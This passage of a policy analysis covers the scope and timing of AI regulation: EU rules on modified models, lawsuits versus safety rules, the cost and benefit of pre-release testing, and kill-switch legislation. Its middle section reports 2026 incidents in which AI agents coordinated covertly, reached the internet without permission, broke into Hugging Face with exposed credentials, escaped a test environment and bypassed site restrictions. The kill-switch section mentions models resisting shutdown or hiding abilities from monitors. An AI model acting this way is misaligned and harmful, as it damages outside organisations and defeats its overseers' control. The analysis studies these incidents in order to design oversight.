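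The EU avoids this by making someone who modifies a model responsible for the result only if the change is very large. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a modification would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ to qualify. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole training of Mistral Large, a leading French model. If the original figure is unknown and nobody can estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

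A modifier who passes the threshold normally has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full testing duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level, and the hospital's would not.

The weakness of the EU rule is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing requests about weapons takes far less than the rule's threshold of a third of the original computation. The Commission justifies the rule by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the threshold. This suggests that the developer should anticipate smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, when it tests the model before release.

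The EU rules exempt open-source developers from preparing technical documents for regulators and appointing a European representative if anyone can freely use, change and share the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, so a powerful open-weight model faces the same testing duties as a closed one.

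European companies could still become responsible for models they didn't develop. If an American developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, and a European start-up builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission treats the start-up as the model's provider. If the model posed a systemic risk, a start-up of ten people could have to do testing that the much larger developer had avoided.

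American proposals deal mainly with changes that frontier developers make themselves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws and the Great American AI Act draft require a new transparency report when such a developer deploys a "substantial modification". The draft would let the Commerce Department define that phrase, and its duties would apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million. Most small firms that adapt an open-weight model would therefore have no duties under it. That protects useful work, but the adapted model may not be properly tested if the original developer tested its model badly or was too small to be covered.

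*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act may apply even to models that companies never release publicly. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act covers models used internally for work that is essential to providing a service or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

### Catastrophes and harm to users

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states did so on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and the courts have not yet decided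 the cases.

An audit under the FRONTIER Act would not have to examine any of this. The bill counts harm as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident, so the deaths of 60 people who separately followed the same bad medical advice from a chatbot would not qualify.

The bill would already require an audit of OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would include harms to users in audits, which would make OpenAI's audit longer but would not extend the mandate to another company. The auditors would need child psychologists and doctors as well as weapons experts. They would also have to test the finished product, because its age checks, memory and tone can matter as much as the underlying model.

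If a mandate covered only frontier developers, a teenager could get the same harmful answers from a company outside its scope. Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, faced a lawsuit in 2024 over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. A company like this can attract millions of young people without using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations to train a model. To protect them, a mandate would have to cover products as well as frontier developers.

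Regulating at the product level would reach far more firms. China does this for public AI services, and its two registers listed 2,200 services and applications in October 2026. If an American law covered the same number and each needed two weeks of one examiner's time a year, the work would occupy more than 90 examiners. They would be spread thinly, with many of them assigned to products such as shopping assistants.

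The cost per user would also be much higher for small products. A $400,000 compliance bill comes to four cents per user for a product with 10 million users, but $80 per user for one with 5,000. Many small products would never launch, as seems to have happened with mobile apps under Europe's privacy law. Some of them might have been safer than the large chatbots they would have competed with.

A legislature could avoid much of this loss by requiring audits only for chatbots that have many users or are aimed at children. It could require developers of other chatbots to follow a few simple rules, such as showing a crisis line to a user who mentions suicide. Congress is considering at least five separate chatbot bills, including the GUARD Act and the SAFE BOTs Act, so it does not have to put these rules into a law on frontier models.

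Regulators can address some harms without requiring audits. Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies also may not sell a system that lacks reasonable safeguards against producing such images. Both rules apply to companies of any size, but neither requires a small firm to pay an auditor before it can start.

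### Three possible scopes

The table compares three ways to combine these choices. The number of companies in the middle row is a guess, and the delays would depend on whether a bad result could block a release.

| Scope | Who is covered | Harms examined | Deployments that could be slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, about five to ten in the United States | Epidemics, major cyberattacks, loss of control | New frontier models and their internal use |
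| Middle | The same companies, smaller developers of powerful open-weight models, and chatbots with many users or aimed at children; perhaps several dozen companies | The same, plus self-harm, delusions and dangerous medical advice in the covered chatbots | Also powerful open-weight releases and major changes to popular chatbots |
| Broad | Every provider of a generative AI product and everyone who modifies a model, probably thousands of organisations | All of these, plus discrimination, privacy and ordinary bad advice | Most new products, including small firms' apps and hospitals' adapted models |

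## When testing should happen: before release, in stages or afterwards

A law that covers the right developers can still require testing of their models at the wrong time. Long before generative AI, economists studied a similar choice between safety rules, which apply before anyone is hurt, and lawsuits, which come afterwards.

### Safety rules and lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

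Lawsuits work well when companies know their products better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm can choose its own precautions. They can also be cheaper to run, since courts deal only with companies accused of causing harm, while a regulator has to check every company. Safety rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. For example, a chatbot company might know of a fault that will do $1 million of damage unless the company spends $500,000 on a repair. It would make the repair if it were certain to pay for the damage, but if it had only a 40% chance of losing a lawsuit, it would expect to pay $400,000 and might leave the fault alone.

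In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount when used alone, and that using both is generally better. This result depends on both tools being flawed. A regulator that knew every company's risks could set the right rule for each, and regulation would be unnecessary if every company could pay in full for the harm it caused and was always sued for it.

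For generative AI, this reasoning favours lawsuits for bad tax advice, where the losses are small enough for a developer to pay and the customer knows whom to blame. It favours rules before release for models that could help cause an epidemic, which could cost more than any developer owns. A chatbot that encourages delusions falls between the two, because the company could pay but the victim's family might struggle to prove what caused the harm.

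Lawsuits can also discourage useful products. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Opponents of mandates who would rely on the courts instead therefore can't assume developers would still release everything they do now.

### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Shavell's model assumes that the regulator knows too little about the risk. With a new technology, the companies may not know much either. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology whose dangers nobody yet understands.

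In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a hidden danger that would appear at an unpredictable time. If it does appear, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that a hidden danger exists. If μ is that probability and λ is the yearly rate at which an existing danger would appear, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ).

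An industry should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the chance that a disaster is about to happen, the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and the damage and lost output that would follow.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a new technology that has a 20% initial chance of a hidden danger. If the danger exists, it would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries that had adopted the technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new one.

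| Years without a disaster | Chance that a danger exists | Industries that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Adoption is slower at the higher rate because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to switch sooner.

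The case for waiting depends on some industries being unable to switch back. If they all could, each should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. The case also depends on the model's assumption that people learn about the dangers as time passes, however many industries have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might also teach people about the dangers, which would favour trying the technology in a few places first.

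The 40 years are not a forecast for AI, partly because the 20% figure is just double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model is more useful for showing that a short wait achieves little by itself. With these figures, four weeks without a disaster would lower the chance of a hidden danger from 20% to about 19.94%. A four-week delay is therefore worthwhile only if somebody uses it to run tests that reveal much more than waiting would.

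Companies in the model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy, which the paper calls a regulatory sandbox, is to let industries that could do little harm use the technology freely and make the others wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation in their model if the regulator knows roughly which uses are dangerous.

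### An example of when a test pays

This example uses invented figures to compare the harm a test prevents with the cost of the delay. A developer has finished a model, and testing it takes four weeks. Each week of delay costs users and the developer $50 million. There is a 1% chance that the model has a defect that would cause $100 billion of harm, and the test catches half of such defects. If the developer released the model with the defect, a recall would still avert half the harm.

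1. The expected harm without a test or a recall is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The test would catch the defects behind $500 million of this, but a recall would have averted half of that amount. The test therefore averts $250 million.
2. The four-week delay costs $200 million.
3. The test also wrongly fails 5% of safe models, which then wait another 12 weeks at a cost of $600 million each. That adds about $30 million on average.

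The test is worth $20 million more than it costs. The table shows how easily the answer changes.

| Assumption | Harm averted by the test | Cost of delay and false alarms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $250 million | $230 million | Gain of $20 million |
| Recall averts 60% of the harm | $200 million | $230 million | Loss of $30 million |
| Recall is impossible | $500 million | $230 million | Gain of $270 million |
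| Selected customers use the model during the review | $200 million | $46 million | Gain of $154 million |

In the last row, the early customers receive 80% of the model's benefit while everyone else waits. The test prevents a fifth less harm because a defect could do damage while those customers are using the model. Testing is still easily worthwhile because most of the loss from the delay is gone.

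The answer also depends heavily on the chance of a defect. With the original figures, the test is not worth its cost if that chance is below about 0.92%, and nobody can estimate the risk from a new model so precisely. The test would avert $25 million in harm if the chance were 0.1%, and $2.5 billion if it were 10%. The accuracy of tests is also uncertain.

The example leaves out the testers' pay, but this hardly matters, since a dozen specialists at $300,000 a year would cost less than $300,000 for four weeks. A more serious omission is that tests and recalls may deal with the same defects. If the test mostly caught faults that users would have reported on the first day, a recall would have averted more than half of that harm, and the test would be worth less. But a developer that expects a test may fix faults beforehand, and some of the four weeks could overlap with its own launch preparations.

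The figures are also based on the assumption that a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. People who especially want to avoid catastrophes would accept a longer delay. But delaying a model that would help hospitals defend against hackers could itself cause serious harm.

### Harm before the release date

The example counts only harm a model does after release, but in 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

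The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives these dates:

- **12 May:** during a training run, an AI agent left a note for other agents that were supposed to be working separately.
- **26 May:** an agent reached the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. It closed some of the gaps and later restarted its hacking tests.
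- **10–12 July:** agents found exposed Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials and broke into the company's systems.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI (2026) said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, with some safeguards reduced. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law requiring approval before release would therefore never have required anyone to examine the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on public sale, was also involved.

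The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. OpenAI also missed a chance to act sooner, as some staff noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these were.

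OpenAI did pause another model before release, in a separate incident, after it had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic had similar problems, disclosing in July that Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among the models that had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-deployment tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

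The company discovered another such incident in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed some tests with internet access. Staff found them while gathering records for METR, and one showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. An outside examiner's request seems to have led to the discovery, which is good evidence for periodic audits of a company's past records.

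Anthropic disclosed milder behaviour on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world effects were minimal, and it briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

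These cases weaken the argument for testing models only at release. Criminals generally can't misuse a model until the public can get it, so testing for that danger just before release still makes sense. But a test at that point is too late if the model escapes its developer's control during training.

The SAFE AI Act's tests would come earlier, before internal use, but that may still be too late, because the first signs of trouble at OpenAI appeared during training. The break-in happened during the kind of test that a mandate might require, which is another reason for a law to require secure test environments.

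Audits of how a company runs its training and testing would help, but their timing matters. The agents left their first note 59 days before they found the Hugging Face credentials. An auditor who looked for signs of trouble on one randomly chosen day every six months would have had only about a one in three chance of visiting during those 59 days. An auditor who checked whether test machines could reach the internet might have found the weakness before any agent used it. Continuous monitoring, with someone responsible for acting on the alerts, would make detection depend less on chance.

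### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah is trying a staged approach with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The company, Nolla Health, can offer the service to adults in the state for a year, until 5 October 2027. The system chooses from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

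1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day.
3. In the third stage, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

This lets patients benefit while the state gathers evidence from real use. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If that rate holds, doctors should disagree with fewer than four of the first 100 prescriptions, and a much higher number would be an early warning of a problem.

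Rare errors are harder to find. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing such a case would be about 10% among 100 patients and about 39% among 500. The consequences of missing one are limited because the treatments are mild and each prescription affects one person. A law that copied this approach should also set an error rate at which closer oversight continues or returns, since reaching the 100th patient does not by itself show that the system is safe.

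Utah also relies partly on liability. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from disclaiming responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs, and provides for outside auditors whom the office has vetted. This is close to the combination that Shavell's model supports.

The state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review before sale. If it is, patients might be using the product before the FDA has authorized it.

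Staged release like Utah's is suited to finding faults that appear often enough for doctors to notice, but it would reveal much less about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic. To address that danger, a developer can release a model first to customers it trusts, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, though their good behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do after a wider release.

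### Deadlines and updates

If a regulator misses a deadline, the law can treat its silence as consent, much as it did for new drugs before 1962. Whether it should depends on whether the developer can recall the model. In the invented example, suppose that one review in four needs another four weeks. If recall were possible, waiting for these late reviews would cost an average of about $57 million per model, including extra false alarms, and avert about $63 million of harm, so it would make little difference whether silence counted as consent. If recall were impossible, waiting would avert $125 million of harm for the same cost. Silence should therefore not count as consent for a powerful open-weight model. For a model that its developer can switch off, the regulator could allow the release and finish the tests while people used it.

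Developers also update models after release, and an update can add a new danger. But a full test of every update may not be worth the delay. If a minor update is worth $10 million a week, a one-week retest would cost about $16 million, including losses from false alarms. With the example's other figures unchanged, the retest would be worth its cost only if the update had at least a one in 1,600 chance of introducing a $100 billion defect.

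A correction to a chatbot's tone is very unlikely to do that. The chance is higher when a developer gives a model new tools, weakens its safeguards or finds that its hacking ability has increased sharply. A law could require an independent retest before release for changes like these and let the developer test smaller changes itself. The version number is a poor guide to which changes need an independent retest, because a developer could make a major change without updating it.

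### Reporting incidents and shutting models down

Incident reports can alert a regulator between scheduled checks, but only if the right people at the company recognise what has happened. If OpenAI had reported the unauthorised internet access of 26 May within 72 hours, the time limit in the FRONTIER Act, the government would have known six weeks before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials. But under the bill, the 72 hours might not have started until OpenAI's leaders understood what some of their staff had seen.

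A House bill introduced on 23 July would add a power to act after an incident. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. It covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from models that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, though officials could change these definitions.

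Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Reportable incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or acting in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. The Homeland Security Secretary could then order a proportionate response. The bill also calls for officials to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or returning to an earlier version. A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

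The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, even though Lieu has cited such hacks as a reason to pass it in 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill's definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Congress could avoid this dispute by rewriting the definition.

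A mistaken shutdown would also be expensive. At $50 million a week, a 19-day suspension, the length of Fable 5's, would cost about $136 million. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

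A reliable way to shut models down could reduce the need for delays before release. In the example, raising the share of harm that a recall averts from 50% to 60% was enough to make the four-week test not worth the delay. Shutting a model down this way would not work if its weights were open.
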